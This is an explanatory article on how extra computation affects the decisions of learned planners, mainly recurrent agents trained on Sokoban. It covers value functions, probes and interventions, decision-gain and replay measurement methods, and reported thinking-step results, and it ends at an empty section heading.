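# Whether extra computation improves the decisions of learned planners, and how internal value representations are tested

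## Learned planners, thinking steps and value functions

A learned planner is a trained system that computes over possible future actions before it acts, such as a chess program that uses a neural network to help examine thousands of continuations. Some networks also seem to qualify even though they contain no search procedure written by a programmer. Many of these systems can compute for longer before choosing a move, which may improve the move, make it worse or leave it unchanged. Researchers can test the effect by letting the agent play with different amounts of computation. They can also train small statistical models to predict the agent's future moves or expected reward from the network's internal activity.

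Most of the evidence comes from agents that learned the puzzle game Sokoban through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward.

### Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player moves around a grid of walls and floor, one square at a time, and has to get every box onto a target square. Walking into a box pushes it one square forward, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The player cannot pull boxes. Any box may go on any target.

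The game is hard because the player cannot pull boxes. To push a box to the right, the player has to stand on its left. If a box is in a corner, with walls above it and to its left, the player cannot get behind it to push it down or to the right, and the walls stop it from moving up or to the left. The box can never move again, so if the corner is not a target, the level can no longer be solved, although the game continues.

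Other fatal pushes involve no corner and are much harder to spot. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) shows a level in which the agent pushes one box one square to the right. Then, while trying to bring a second box to its target, it cuts a third box off from its target. When the same network is given six extra steps of computation before its first move, it handles the boxes in a different order and solves the level.

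Sokoban is PSPACE-complete for boards of arbitrary size, as Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) note in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Roughly, this means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. The levels in these experiments are small ten-by-ten grids. A border of wall leaves an eight-by-eight area to play in, and each level has four boxes and four targets. The levels come in three sets, whose sizes Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2018) list in the public collection *boxoban levels*.

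| Set | Number of levels | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 900,000 training, 100,000 validation, 1,000 test | Output of a random level generator, without repeats |
| Medium | 450,000 training, 50,000 validation | New levels that a small trained network failed in ten attempts |
| Hard | 3,332 | Levels from a separate medium set that a larger trained network failed in ten attempts |

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) describes how the levels were selected. The medium set contains levels that a small network failed to solve. This network belonged to the same family as the agents that researchers later tested, but its memory was reset at every time step, so it could not carry work over from one step to the next. Extra computation probably helps more on these levels than on Sokoban levels in general, so a gain on the medium set is a poor estimate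 of the gain elsewhere.

### Returns, values and critics

At each time step the environment is in some *state*, which in Sokoban is the layout of the board. The agent observes this state and takes an *action*. Its *policy* assigns a probability to each available action. After each action, the agent receives a *reward*. In the version of Sokoban that Taufeeque and colleagues use, the reward is −0.1 for every step, +1 for placing a box on a target, −1 for removing a box from a target, and +10 for finishing the level. Solving a level with four boxes therefore gives a total reward of 14, minus 0.1 for each step taken.

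The *return* is the sum of the rewards from now on, with later rewards scaled down by a *discount* γ between 0 and 1:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

The Sokoban agents use γ = 0.97, so a bonus of 10 counts for about 4.0 when it is thirty steps away and about 2.2 when it is fifty steps away.

Suppose three boxes are already on targets and the last one is two squares to the left of the last free target, with the player directly behind it. Two pushes finish the level. The first push yields −0.1 and the second yields −0.1 + 1 + 10 = 10.9, so the return is −0.1 + 0.97 × 10.9, or about 10.47. If the player instead steps back, returns and pushes twice, the reward of 10.9 arrives two steps later and the return drops to about 9.66. Roughly three quarters of that loss comes from the discount and the rest from the step penalty.

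A *value function* gives the expected return, and it comes in two forms. V(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows its policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. Here Q is 10.47 for pushing and 9.66 for stepping back, if the policy plays correctly from then on. Should the policy push with probability 0.9 and step back with probability 0.1 on this one move, V is the weighted average:

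V(s) = 0.9 × 10.47 + 0.1 × 9.66 ≈ 10.39

Both functions are defined for a particular policy. A board that an expert could finish in twenty moves has a low value for an agent that will push a box into a corner on its third move. Once the last box is stuck, the agent receives only step penalties, so with a hundred steps left the position's value is about −3.2.

The agent has to learn an estimate of its value function, and the part of the network that produces this estimate is the *critic*. In the training method that Guez and colleagues use, the network outputs both a policy and the critic's prediction. If the return after an action is higher than the critic predicted, the training step makes that action more likely, and if it is lower, less likely. Using the critic's prediction as a baseline makes these updates less noisy. The prediction can be wrong. If the critic outputs 9.0 in the position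 above, the value is still 10.39 and the critic's error is 1.39.

The critic estimates V rather than Q, so it produces one number for the present situation and does not rank the available moves. The trained agent picks its moves from the policy output alone.

### What one more step of computation is

"More computation" means something different in each type of learned planner, and results carry over from one type to another only with care.

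A recurrent network updates its memory, called the *hidden state*, at every time step. Researchers can therefore give it extra computation by showing it the same observation again and discarding the action it outputs. Taufeeque and colleagues call these extra time steps *thinking steps*. The board stays the same during a thinking step, but the hidden state changes, which may change the network's next action. Guez and colleagues introduced the procedure for these agents, using up to ten such steps at the start of an episode.

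Tree search uses extra computation to run more *simulations*. MuZero, a DeepMind program, is the standard example. It learns a model of its environment and runs Monte Carlo tree search on that model. In each simulation, it follows promising actions down the tree of positions explored so far, adds a new position at the end, and estimates its value with a network. It then uses the estimate to update the average values of the actions along the way. After the last simulation, it picks its move from these statistics. AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, searches in much the same way but uses the true rules of the game instead of a learned model.

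A trajectory optimiser, common in robot control, works on whole sequences of actions. A learned model predicts where a candidate sequence would lead, and an objective gives that prediction a numerical score. In each round of revision, called a *refinement*, the program might adjust the actions in the direction that raises the score, or try random variations and keep the best. The model then predicts again. The score is based on the model's prediction, so the result in the real environment can be different.

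A feed-forward network has no memory to update and always computes the same answer for the same position, so researchers can only compare its successive layers. The best-studied case is the policy network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. It has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters, according to *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). The full engine runs a tree search around this network, but *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) examines only the network, which takes a single board and outputs a probability for every legal move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) converts the activations at the input and after each of the 15 layers into separate policies, then runs a tournament among these sixteen policies, with 200 standard openings for each pairing.

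Comparing layers gives weaker evidence about extra computation than testing a thinking step does. The network always runs all its layers when it plays, and its training rewarded only the output of the last one. If layer 15 plays better than layer 8, the calculation makes progress between those layers, but this doesn't show whether adding a sixteenth layer would help.

The types also differ in how easily researchers can inspect them. Tree search and trajectory optimisers assign explicit numbers to the options they consider, and a researcher can print those numbers and compare them with what happens in play. Recurrent and feed-forward networks have no such list, so researchers have to infer anything resembling a plan, or an estimate of its value, indirectly from the activations.

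### The Deep Repeating ConvLSTM

The main Sokoban agent is a recurrent network called the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, or DRC. Guez and colleagues designed it to test whether a network could learn to plan without built-in planning components. They trained it on reward alone, without giving it the rules of Sokoban or a search procedure. Such an agent is called *model-free*.

The network is built from convolutional LSTMs. An ordinary LSTM carries a list of numbers from step to step, and learned gates control what it keeps, overwrites and passes on. The convolutional version carries one such list for every square of the board and updates each list using those of the same square and its immediate neighbours. Because the memory is laid out like the board, researchers can later examine what the network has stored about a given square. Local updates alone would spread information slowly, so every layer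 also receives a summary of its own activity across the whole board, made from averages and maxima.

The version in most of the experiments is DRC(3,3). It has three such layers and runs through all of them three times per time step. Each run through the layers is a *tick*. If s is the hidden state, i the encoded image of the board and f one tick, then

sₜ = f(f(f(sₜ₋₁, iₜ), iₜ), iₜ)

The output of the third layer feeds back into the first at the next tick. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the same trained network, counts nine layers of sequential computation for each move. After the third tick, a small fully connected network with 256 hidden units turns the result into action probabilities and the critic's prediction.

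One thinking step gives the network three more ticks. An ordinary move also gives it three ticks, and because the hidden state persists from one time step to the next, the network can keep working out its route while the player is walking. The DRC(3,3) trained by Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues has only the four moves and no action for standing still, so the experimenters always impose its thinking steps.

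The network is small by current standards. Taufeeque and colleagues count 1,285,125 parameters in their reconstruction. Guez and colleagues reported 2,042,376 for the original, but confirmed in private correspondence that the two networks are of comparable size and that some of the printed figures were typographical errors. The reconstructed agent trained for about 2 billion game steps, all on unfiltered levels, with the discount of 0.97. After training, it solved 99.3% of the unfiltered test levels and 76.6% of the medium validation levels, with a limit of 120 steps per level. Guez and colleagues report 95% on medium levels, but that is the best result across agents, some of which were trained on the medium set itself.

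Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3), which is not interchangeable with the reconstruction. It was trained for 250 million steps, about an eighth as many, and solves 97.3% of the unfiltered test levels. It receives the board as a grid of symbols rather than an image. Its penalty per step is 0.01, the figure Guez and colleagues also give, compared with 0.1 in the reconstruction. Wasted moves therefore reduce its reward less, although the discount still penalizes delay.

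### Probes and interventions

A *probe* is a simple model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a quantity from a network's activations while keeping the network fixed. Taufeeque and colleagues record the DRC's hidden state while it plays, and for each square they take the 192 numbers that the three layers store there. They train the probe to predict from these numbers the direction in which the agent will next push a box off that square, if it ever does. The correct answers come from what the agent does in the rest of the episode. A probe can also predict a number, such as the return that the critic predicts.

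On most squares, no box ever moves, so a probe that always answered "never" would usually be right. The studies therefore report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the probe's positive answers that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases it finds). A probe might also compute the answer from the board layout without relying on the network's computation. To check for this, Bush and colleagues train the same kind of probe on the raw observation and measure how much worse it does.

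Even a very accurate probe shows only that the information is present in a readable form. The network might store it and never use it. An *intervention* tests for use: the researchers edit the activations so that the probe's reading changes, and then watch whether the behaviour changes to match. Let h be the activations at a square and p the weights of the probe for "a box will move up from here", so that the probe's reading is the product h·p. Taufeeque and colleagues replace h by

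h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h·p)

This is the smallest edit that raises the reading to a chosen level α, and it leaves h unchanged where the reading is already that high. They also set the readings for the competing directions to zero. They measure success as the share of cases in which the agent's action changes accordingly. Bush and colleagues instead add the probe's weights to the activations regardless of the reading. Their test levels have a short route and a long one, and the edit counts as a success if the agent solves the level by the long route, which it would not take without the edit.

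The strength α needs tuning because an edit that is too small does nothing, and one that is too large can make the agent move randomly. A failed intervention is therefore weaker evidence than a successful one.

### Plans and search

Guez and colleagues chose to define planning by an agent's behavior rather than its internal mechanism. They asked whether the agent copes with new levels, learns from little data and makes good use of extra time, as a planner would. They argued that if a network were trained to imitate a planner almost perfectly, it would be hard to deny that it is a planner merely because of how it works inside.

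Probes allowed later authors to define planning more specifically. Taufeeque and colleagues define a *plan* as a sequence of future actions. A network *causally represents* its plan if a simple model can read those actions from the current hidden state with sufficient accuracy, and if editing the hidden state changes the actions as the same model predicts. *Search*, a more demanding notion, involves generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating the predicted outcome of each, and selecting the one with the highest value.

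A network can have a plan in this sense without searching. For example, it might use learned rules of thumb to lay down a single route and then follow it. Bush and colleagues, by contrast, say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and lets them influence its actions. They accept the avoidance or repair of a bad plan as evidence of evaluation. An agent that drafts one route, finds an obstacle in it and reroutes would therefore be planning by their definition. Taufeeque and colleagues would not call this search, because the agent never compared competing plans. Some of the disagreement over what the DRC does comes from this difference in definitions.

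Value functions matter especially for the stricter notion. To choose among several routes, a network needs a value estimate for each that it can compare with the others, whereas a stored route needs no estimate. The critic does not provide these estimates because it outputs only a single number for the current position.

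## Measuring whether extra computation changes and improves an action

Extra computation can improve an agent's current action only by changing it, and the new action may be worse than the original. Researchers therefore measure how often the chosen action changes and how much the changes raise or lower return.

### Change rate and decision gain

Let aₖ be the action that an agent chooses in state s after k units of extra computation, which may be thinking steps, simulations or refinements. Let aₘ be its choice in the same state after a larger number m. The *change rate* is the share of decisions on which the two actions differ, P(aₖ ≠ aₘ). The *decision gain* is the average difference in true expected return:

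decision gain = E[Q(s, aₘ) − Q(s, aₖ)]

When both amounts of computation lead to the same action, the difference inside the brackets is zero. Only the changed decisions contribute, so the gain is a product:

decision gain = P(aₖ ≠ aₘ) × E[Q(s, aₘ) − Q(s, aₖ) | aₖ ≠ aₘ]

In an invented example, a researcher compares an agent's choices with and without six thinking steps on 1,000 decisions, and 120 of them change. The new action is better by 0.30 in 70 cases and worse by 0.20 in the other 50. The total gain is 70 × 0.30 − 50 × 0.20 = 11, so the decision gain is 11/1,000 = 0.011. Multiplying the change rate (120/1,000 = 0.12) by the average gain among changed actions (11/120 ≈ 0.092) gives the same result.

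In the version of Sokoban that penalizes each move by 0.1, that gain is about a ninth of the penalty for one wasted move. But it is an average, and the extra computation improves some decisions and worsens others by larger amounts. An agent that used the extra computation only on the 70 decisions it improves would gain 0.021 per decision, almost twice as much.

A researcher cannot tell whether the agent improved from the change rate alone, or from the share of changes that were improvements. If the 70 better actions had gained 0.20 each and the 50 worse ones had lost 0.30 each, most changes would still be improvements, but the decision gain would be −0.001. Some changes also make no difference. A player who has to walk one square up and one square left can often do so in either order, and switching the order raises the change rate without affecting the return.

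### The value of a computation

The decision gain summarizes the results of many past decisions, but a program deciding whether to keep computing needs to forecast the benefit of continuing. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a theory of such forecasts in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). Metareasoning is reasoning about which computations to perform. *Learning to select computations* (2017) restates their definition of the value of a computation as the expected improvement in decision quality from performing it and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of the computations.

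Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, turn this into a decision problem of its own. At each point the program can stop and take the action that looks best, or pay a cost c and perform one more computation. Let μᵢ be the expected utility of action i, given the results so far. If the program stops after N computations, its expected net utility is

E[maxᵢ μᵢ(at the end) − cN]

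If the program may perform only one more computation, the value of that computation is

E[maxᵢ μᵢ(afterwards)] − maxᵢ μᵢ(now) − c

Suppose action A is worth 5 for certain, while action B is worth 0 or 6 with equal probability. B's average is 3, so the program currently prefers A. A computation that reveals B's worth leads to a switch half the time, with a gain of 1, so it is worth 0.5 before its cost. If B could only be worth 2 or 4, the same computation would reveal just as much about B, but A would remain the better action whatever the result. The computation would be worth nothing. Russell (1990), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, gives the general formula for a computation that re-evaluates a move other than the current favourite:

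expected benefit = ∫ p(x)(x − α) dx, for x from α upwards

Here α is the value of the current best move and p(x) is the probability density of the other move's new value. Only new values above α count. Russell calls a position in the search tree irrelevant if no change in its value could alter which move looks best, and his program skips such positions.

The same condition applies to planners that search in learned world models. *DeepJEPA* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a planner that samples many candidate action sequences, keeps those with the lowest predicted costs, and samples new candidates that resemble them. Extra computation refines the predictions and so changes the costs. The paper proves that the planner keeps the same candidates if the largest change in any cost is less than half the gap between the worst candidate it keeps and the best one it rejects. Its next round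 of sampling then stays the same, even though the costs have changed. For example, if those two candidates cost 4.0 and 4.6, changes smaller than 0.3 cannot reverse their order, even if one cost rises and the other falls.

A computation can be very informative and still have almost no value for the decision. If two actions are nearly equal in value, finding out which is better removes all doubt about the best action but hardly raises the return. Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, constructs problems in which the most informative computation has an arbitrarily small fraction of the value of the most valuable one. So an agent may gain very little from thinking steps that sharpen its action probabilities.

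The one-step formula treats the next computation as the last. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, used this assumption in an Othello program that soundly beat a standard search, but they also showed that it is untenable in general, because it often takes several computations to change which action is chosen. Suppose action A is worth 5, action B's current estimate is 3, and each computation moves that estimate up or down by 1.5 with equal probability. After one computation the estimate is 4.5 or 1.5, so the program still chooses A and the one-step value is zero. Two upward moves in a row, with probability 1/4, bring B to 6, which is 1 more than A. Planning up to two computations is therefore worth 0.25 before subtracting any penalty for computation. The program can stop if the first result is bad, so it performs 1.5 computations on average,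 and the plan is worthwhile if the penalty per computation is less than about 0.17.

In a test by Hay and colleagues with 25 possible actions, the program that followed the one-step rule stopped improving because it quickly reached points where no single computation could change its choice. Likewise, if the change rate is zero after one thinking step, ten steps could still have an effect, so experiments need to test several values of m, the number of thinking steps.

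Computation can also improve a later decision. *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (Sezener and Dayan, 2020) illustrates this with two rooms, one with two boxes of money and the other with five. A person chooses a room and then opens one box. If each box holds 0 or 100 with equal probability, both rooms are worth 50 to someone who has to pick a box blindly. For someone who can look into every box after entering, the two-box room is worth 75 and the five-box room about 97, because the five-box room is more likely to contain a box holding 100. Looking inside improves the choice of box but does not change the choice of room, which the person has already made.

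Sezener and Dayan show that a common formula for the value of computation can miss such benefits. The formula compares the new best action with the old choice, using updated estimates for both, so a computation has positive value only if it might change the chosen action. A search that follows this formula can stop before it finds the best action when the program's estimates assume that it will do no further computing before its later moves.

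Tuisov proves that, without a penalty for computation, the one-step value of a computation is never negative for a program that always takes the best action given its beliefs, since such a program can ignore the new result. The learned planners have no such guarantee. A thinking step overwrites the hidden state of a recurrent agent, and a trajectory optimiser follows its own score even when the score is wrong. Their measured decision gain can therefore be negative even before subtracting a penalty for computation.

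The loss from extra thinking depends on the task. A Sokoban board does not change while the agent thinks. *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) studies versions of Pac-Man and Tetris in which the game continues while the planner runs, so the situation has changed by the time the planner finds a better move. In the invented example above, the six thinking steps are worthwhile on average only if the total loss from them is less than 0.011 in units of return.

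### Better by which standard

The value Q(s, a) depends on how play continues after action a, so measuring any decision gain requires a reference policy for the remaining moves. One option is optimal play, which gives the value function Q\*. In a small Sokoban level, an exact solver can find optimal play by searching until it proves that no better solution exists. The solver must maximise the same return as the agent. The shortest solution may not have the highest return, because the discount also rewards placing individual boxes early.

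Sezener and Dayan measure *regret*, the difference in Q\* between the best available action and the chosen one. A decision gain calculated with Q\* is the amount by which extra computation reduces regret. If the agent already chooses an optimal action, the gain cannot be positive.

The other option is to use the agent's own later play. The researcher forces the agent to take aₖ, lets it finish the episode, and does the same with aₘ. If the agent or the environment is stochastic, each action needs many runs. The researcher must also state how much computation the agent gets on later moves, because an agent with six thinking steps per move may complete a plan that it would fail to complete with none.

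These references can disagree about the same change. Suppose one box is left in an invented level. Route A takes 10 steps and route B takes 20. With the rewards and discount that Taufeeque and colleagues use, flawless play is worth about 7.5 on A and 4.6 on B. But A includes a tricky turn, where the agent jams the box half the time, and on B it does so only once in twenty attempts. A jam early on is worth about −3.2. For this agent the expected returns are

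A: 0.5 × 7.5 + 0.5 × (−3.2) ≈ 2.1

B: 0.95 × 4.6 + 0.05 × (−3.2) ≈ 4.2

If the thinking steps switch the agent from B to A, the change gains about 2.8 assuming optimal play afterward, but loses about 2.1 assuming the agent's own play. The agent will therefore score lower, even though a perfect player would prefer A.

Researchers can judge a changed action by the agent's own later play or by an exact solver. They need the agent's later play to predict its results, but an exact solver is better for testing whether its choices move closer to optimal ones. The two usually agree when a move makes a level unsolvable, because no later play can then solve it. Researchers cannot use the agent's critic, or a planner's score for its own plan, as the reference, because extra computation may change the action by exploiting an error in that estimate.

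### Computation that carries over to later moves

Multiplying the change rate by the average gain captures the full benefit of extra computation only if that computation affects the future solely through the present action. This condition fails for a recurrent agent because its thinking steps also change the hidden state it carries into its next move. For example, the agent might move up with or without extra computation, but after the thinking steps it may have stored a better order for moving the boxes. In that case, the change rate on this move is zero, but the expected return has increased.

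The calculation therefore has to include the hidden state. Let hₖ and hₘ be the hidden states after the smaller and larger amounts of computation, and let Q(s, h, a) be the expected return when the agent takes action a and continues from hidden state h. The full effect of the extra steps has two parts:

Q(s, hₘ, aₘ) − Q(s, hₖ, aₖ) = [Q(s, hₖ, aₘ) − Q(s, hₖ, aₖ)] + [Q(s, hₘ, aₘ) − Q(s, hₖ, aₘ)]

The first bracket is the effect of the new action, and it is zero if the action stays the same. The second bracket is the effect of what the agent carries forward, which can be positive or negative whether or not the action changes.

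Planners with explicit search also carry computation forward from one move to the next. Many Go programs, for example, keep the simulations that remain relevant after a move. Hay and colleagues tested a program that estimated the value of each simulation as though it would discard the results after the move. The program won 64% of its games against standard tree search in one setting on a 9 × 9 board, and it won more when neither program could reuse simulations. The researchers had expected this increase, because the game without reuse came closer to the assumptions behind their estimates. Tuisov's theory excludes thinking interleaved with acting.

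Comparing an agent that thinks before every move with one that never does cannot isolate any of these effects. Once the agents choose different actions, they face different boards, and their later decisions are no longer comparable. A *single-decision replay* avoids the problem:

1. The researcher records an episode up to a chosen decision and saves everything that affects what follows, including the environment, the observation history, the hidden state or unfinished plan, and the state of the random number generator.
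2. From this identical starting point, the agent makes the decision several times with different amounts of computation.
3. After the decision, every branch gets the same fixed amount of computation per move, and the agent plays to the end.

Any difference between the branches then comes from the computation at that one decision. Chen (2026) used this design in *When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models* to study PushT, a simulated pushing task. Chen gave one round of planning 4, 8 or 12 updates and every later round 8. Each branch started with the same unfinished plan, and Chen first checked that replaying a history reproduced the uninterrupted run. Guez and colleagues used a similar structure when they gave their agents thinking steps at the start of an episode, where the history before the decision is empty.

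The replay measures both brackets together because each branch keeps its own hidden state or plan. To separate them, the researcher adds a branch that executes aₘ but continues from hₖ. Its average return estimates Q(s, hₖ, aₘ), the term shared by both brackets. However, hₖ may contain a plan that begins with aₖ, and starting with a different action can lower the return. Another branch that executes aₖ and continues from hₘ reverses the order of the calculation. If the two orders give very different results, the effects of the action and the hidden state depend on each other, and the researcher should report only their joint effect.

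### Rescued and lost episodes

An episode often has a simple outcome, such as whether the agent solves the level. When the same levels appear with and without extra computation, an episode is *rescued* if the agent solves it only with the extra computation, and *lost* if it solves it only without. The difference in solve rates depends only on the rescued episodes minus the lost ones. Very different experiments can therefore give the same difference, as in these two invented sets of 1,000 levels:

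| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Solved both times | 690 | 590 |
| Rescued | 30 | 130 |
| Lost | 10 | 110 |
| Solved neither time | 270 | 170 |
| Solve rate without extra computation | 70% | 70% |
| Solve rate with extra computation | 72% | 72% |

In the first experiment, extra computation rarely changes the outcome and usually helps when it does. In the second, it changes almost a quarter of the outcomes and causes nearly as many failures as it prevents. An agent that knew in advance which levels would benefit from extra computation could solve 83% of all levels in the second experiment and 73% in the first.

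McNemar's test is the standard paired test for such counts. It uses only the levels whose outcome changes, because the others carry no information about the direction of the effect. If extra computation were as likely to turn a failure into a success as a success into a failure, the direction of each change would be like a fair coin toss. The probability of at least 30 out of 40 changes going in the same direction would then be about 0.002. For at least 130 out of 240, it would be about 0.22, so the second experiment gives little evidence of improvement. A test that treated the 700 and 720 solved levels as results from two unrelated samples would give a p-value of about 0.32 in both experiments and miss the effect in the first.

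Chen compared a learned planner with a conventional optimiser on only 16 tasks. The planner solved 8 and the optimiser solved 7. The planner solved four tasks that the optimiser failed, and failed three that the optimiser solved, which is as close to an even split as seven differing outcomes allow. Chen had decided beforehand that an improvement would require a net gain of at least three tasks, so this result did not qualify.

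### Controls

A recurrent agent normally sees a new board after each move, but during thinking steps it sees the same board repeatedly. In ordinary Sokoban, this happens only when a move has no effect, such as walking into a wall. A long run of identical observations may push the hidden state into patterns that training never corrected, so a worse move does not necessarily result from bad planning. An improvement may also have another cause, because the hidden state is empty at the start of an episode and the network may just need a few updates before it works normally. Researchers can test this by giving the network the same number of updates on an unrelated board before showing it the real one. If that helps just as much, the benefit does not come from working on this particular level. They can also add the thinking steps in the middle of an episode, when the hidden state is no longer empty.

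If the agent samples its moves, chance alone creates changes. An agent that chooses one action with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1 will pick different actions on 18% of repeated trials with no extra computation at all. Researchers can always take the most probable action instead, or measure the change rate between repeated runs with equal computation and use it as a baseline. For the decision gain, they can avoid sampling the present action altogether by weighting each action's value by its probability:

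decision gain = E[Σₐ (πₘ(a) − πₖ(a)) Q(s, a)]

Here πₖ and πₘ are the action probabilities after k and m units of computation. Planners that sample candidate plans have another source of randomness. Jin and colleagues use the same trained network, starting states and random search seeds when comparing different amounts of computation.

Testing whether an agent allocates its computation well requires comparing agents that use the same total amount. Comparing six extra steps with none can show that the steps help, but not that they help more on this decision than they would on another. In the Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake experiments of Muppidi and colleagues, a plan that takes k frames uses 32 × k simulations, so the average is 32 simulations per frame for every choice of k. Differences in score therefore reflect when the agent plans, not how much computation it uses on average. Agents matched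 on one measure of computation can still differ on another. In *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation*, Orenstein, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained two Atari agents for 40 million decisions each, but one could repeat an action for longer before deciding again, so it saw more of the game. Computation can also become unequal when episodes end on success, because a failing agent keeps playing and uses more.

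The statistical unit is usually the level or scene rather than the individual decision. If the 1,000 decisions in the first invented example were independent, the standard error of the gain would be about 0.003 and the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.005 to 0.017. If they instead came from 20 levels with 50 decisions each, and gains within a level had a correlation of 0.1, the standard error would be √(1 + 49 × 0.1) ≈ 2.4 times as large and the interval would run from −0.003 to 0.025, which includes zero. Chen's replay experiment has 16 starting points but only eight scenes, because two prediction models share each scene. Chen estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing scenes at random, each with all its branches.

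Researchers also need to choose the amounts of computation before they see the outcomes. If they try ten amounts and report the best one, they will overstate the gain on average, even when extra computation does nothing. Alternatively, they can use some levels to choose the amount and measure the gain on others.

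## What extra thinking steps do for agents that play Sokoban

A network that plans should play better when it can compute for longer before acting. Guez and colleagues tested this on DRC networks trained only on unfiltered levels. Five networks each attempted the same 5,000 medium levels with up to ten thinking steps at the start of each level, and the extra steps raised the solve rate by about 5%.

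A fully connected LSTM, whose memory is not laid out like the board, did not improve with extra thinking steps, so recurrence alone does not produce the benefit. Guez and colleagues concluded that the DRC had learned a procedure that refines its answer by repeating the same step. But fully connected LSTMs also play much worse than the DRC, so this one may have had no useful procedure to repeat. A larger one solved 74% of the unfiltered test levels after a billion training steps, compared with 99% for DRC(3,3).

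### The size of the gain

Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the experiment with their reconstructed DRC(3,3). Six thinking steps raised its success rate on the medium validation levels by 4.7%, and the rate dropped slightly beyond 16 steps. They do not specify whether 4.7% means percentage points or a relative increase. The agent solves 76.6% of the levels without thinking steps, so an increase of 4.7 percentage points would bring the rate to 81.3% and remove about a fifth of the failures, while a relative increase of 4.7% would bring it to 80.2% and remove about 15% of them. In their later study of the same network, Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the 4.7% to ten repetitions of the first observation rather than six.

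These discrepancies are small, and the gain is unlikely to be due to chance differences between levels. If the comparison used all 50,000 medium validation levels, the standard error of the difference would be less than 0.3 percentage points. A single trained network could still be unusual, but Guez and colleagues found a similar gain with five networks.

Bush and colleagues gave their own DRC(3,3) zero to five thinking steps on 1,000 medium and hard levels, and it also benefited. Their agent could stand still during training, so it could have seen an unchanged board many times before the test, but the reconstructed agent could not stand still. Since both agents improved, the benefit does not depend on whether the agent could practise waiting.

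### How the gain develops during training

Taufeeque and colleagues also tested the network at different points in its training, comparing eight thinking steps with none. Most of the benefit appeared within the first 70 million of the two billion training steps. It grew a little more until about 200 million steps, then held steady on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones. They speculate that the agent learned when to take extra time to think on medium levels, and so benefited less from the steps the experimenters added.

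The gain from extra thinking steps may also have shrunk because the agent had fewer failures left to fix. It failed 52.1% of the medium levels after 100 million training steps, compared with 23.4% at the end of training. If extra thinking steps let it solve a fifth of the failed levels at both points, the gain would fall from about 10 percentage points to about 5, even though the steps were equally effective on those levels.

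Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their agent after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training, and counted how many more of 1,000 medium levels each copy solved when given five thinking steps. The thinking steps helped more in copies whose future moves probes could read more accurately. This fits the idea that the agent uses the extra time to work on a plan, but the two measures would also be correlated if both improved with training and neither depended on the other.

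### Individual levels

Taufeeque and colleagues describe three medium levels that the agent played both with six thinking steps and with none:

- One is the level described earlier, which the agent solves only with thinking steps because it otherwise cuts a box off from its target.
- In another, the agent without thinking steps walks up and down several times before it pushes anything. After thinking steps, it goes straight to the first box and solves the level in fewer moves.
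- In the last, thinking steps make the agent slower. Without them, it pushes one box part of the way, puts two others in place, and finishes the first on its way back. With them, it starts with a different box and has to backtrack.

Only the first of these levels affects the solve rate. In the other two, the agent succeeds both times, but its return changes because it takes fewer or more steps.

Very long thinking can also turn a success into a failure. The agent solves one level from an outside collection with up to 16 thinking steps, but fails it with 32 or more. It solves another level only with 32 or more. To solve one XSokoban level, the agent needs 128 thinking steps (384 ticks), more than the 120-step limit on its training episodes.

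The experimenters tried seven amounts of thinking on this XSokoban level, and the agent solved it only with the largest. That one success doesn't establish that the level requires so much computation, because a different hidden state can lead to a different path that may happen to work. The case would be stronger if the agent also succeeded with 120, 140 and 160 steps.

### Levels from other collections

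The outside levels vary in size, but the DRC's original output network accepts only ten-by-ten boards, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with probes that read the next action at every square, and combined the readings into a single move. On medium validation levels, this replacement predicted the original network's action with 77.9% accuracy. They then tested the modified agent on 23 collections with 0, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 128 thinking steps. The table lists seven of the collections.

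| Collection | Levels | Solved without thinking steps | Best result | Thinking steps at best result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dimitri & Yorick | 61 | 86.9% | 93.4% | 2 |
| Sokoban Jr. 1 | 60 | 85.0% | 85.0% | 0 |
| Simple Sokoban | 61 | 55.7% | 62.3% | 16 |
| Microban | 155 | 31.0% | 31.6% | 64 |
| Yoshio Automatic | 52 | 28.8% | 36.5% | 2 |
| Howard's 1st set | 100 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 0 |
| XSokoban | 40 | 2.5% | 5.0% | 128 |

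Extra thinking steps produce no gain in 12 of the 23 level collections, and in six of those the agent solves no levels with any number of steps. Five other collections, including Microban and XSokoban, gain one level each. Converted from percentages to levels, the results are 314 of 1,164 levels solved without thinking steps and 341 with the best number of steps for each collection. This gain of 27 levels overstates the benefit because the best number was chosen after seeing the results.

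The small gain may be partly due to the replacement output, which sometimes picks a different move than the original network would. Many of the levels are also larger or have more boxes than those the agent trained on. More thinking steps do not let the agent solve arbitrarily difficult levels, and they usually don't help if it cannot construct a workable route.

### Comparison with A\* search

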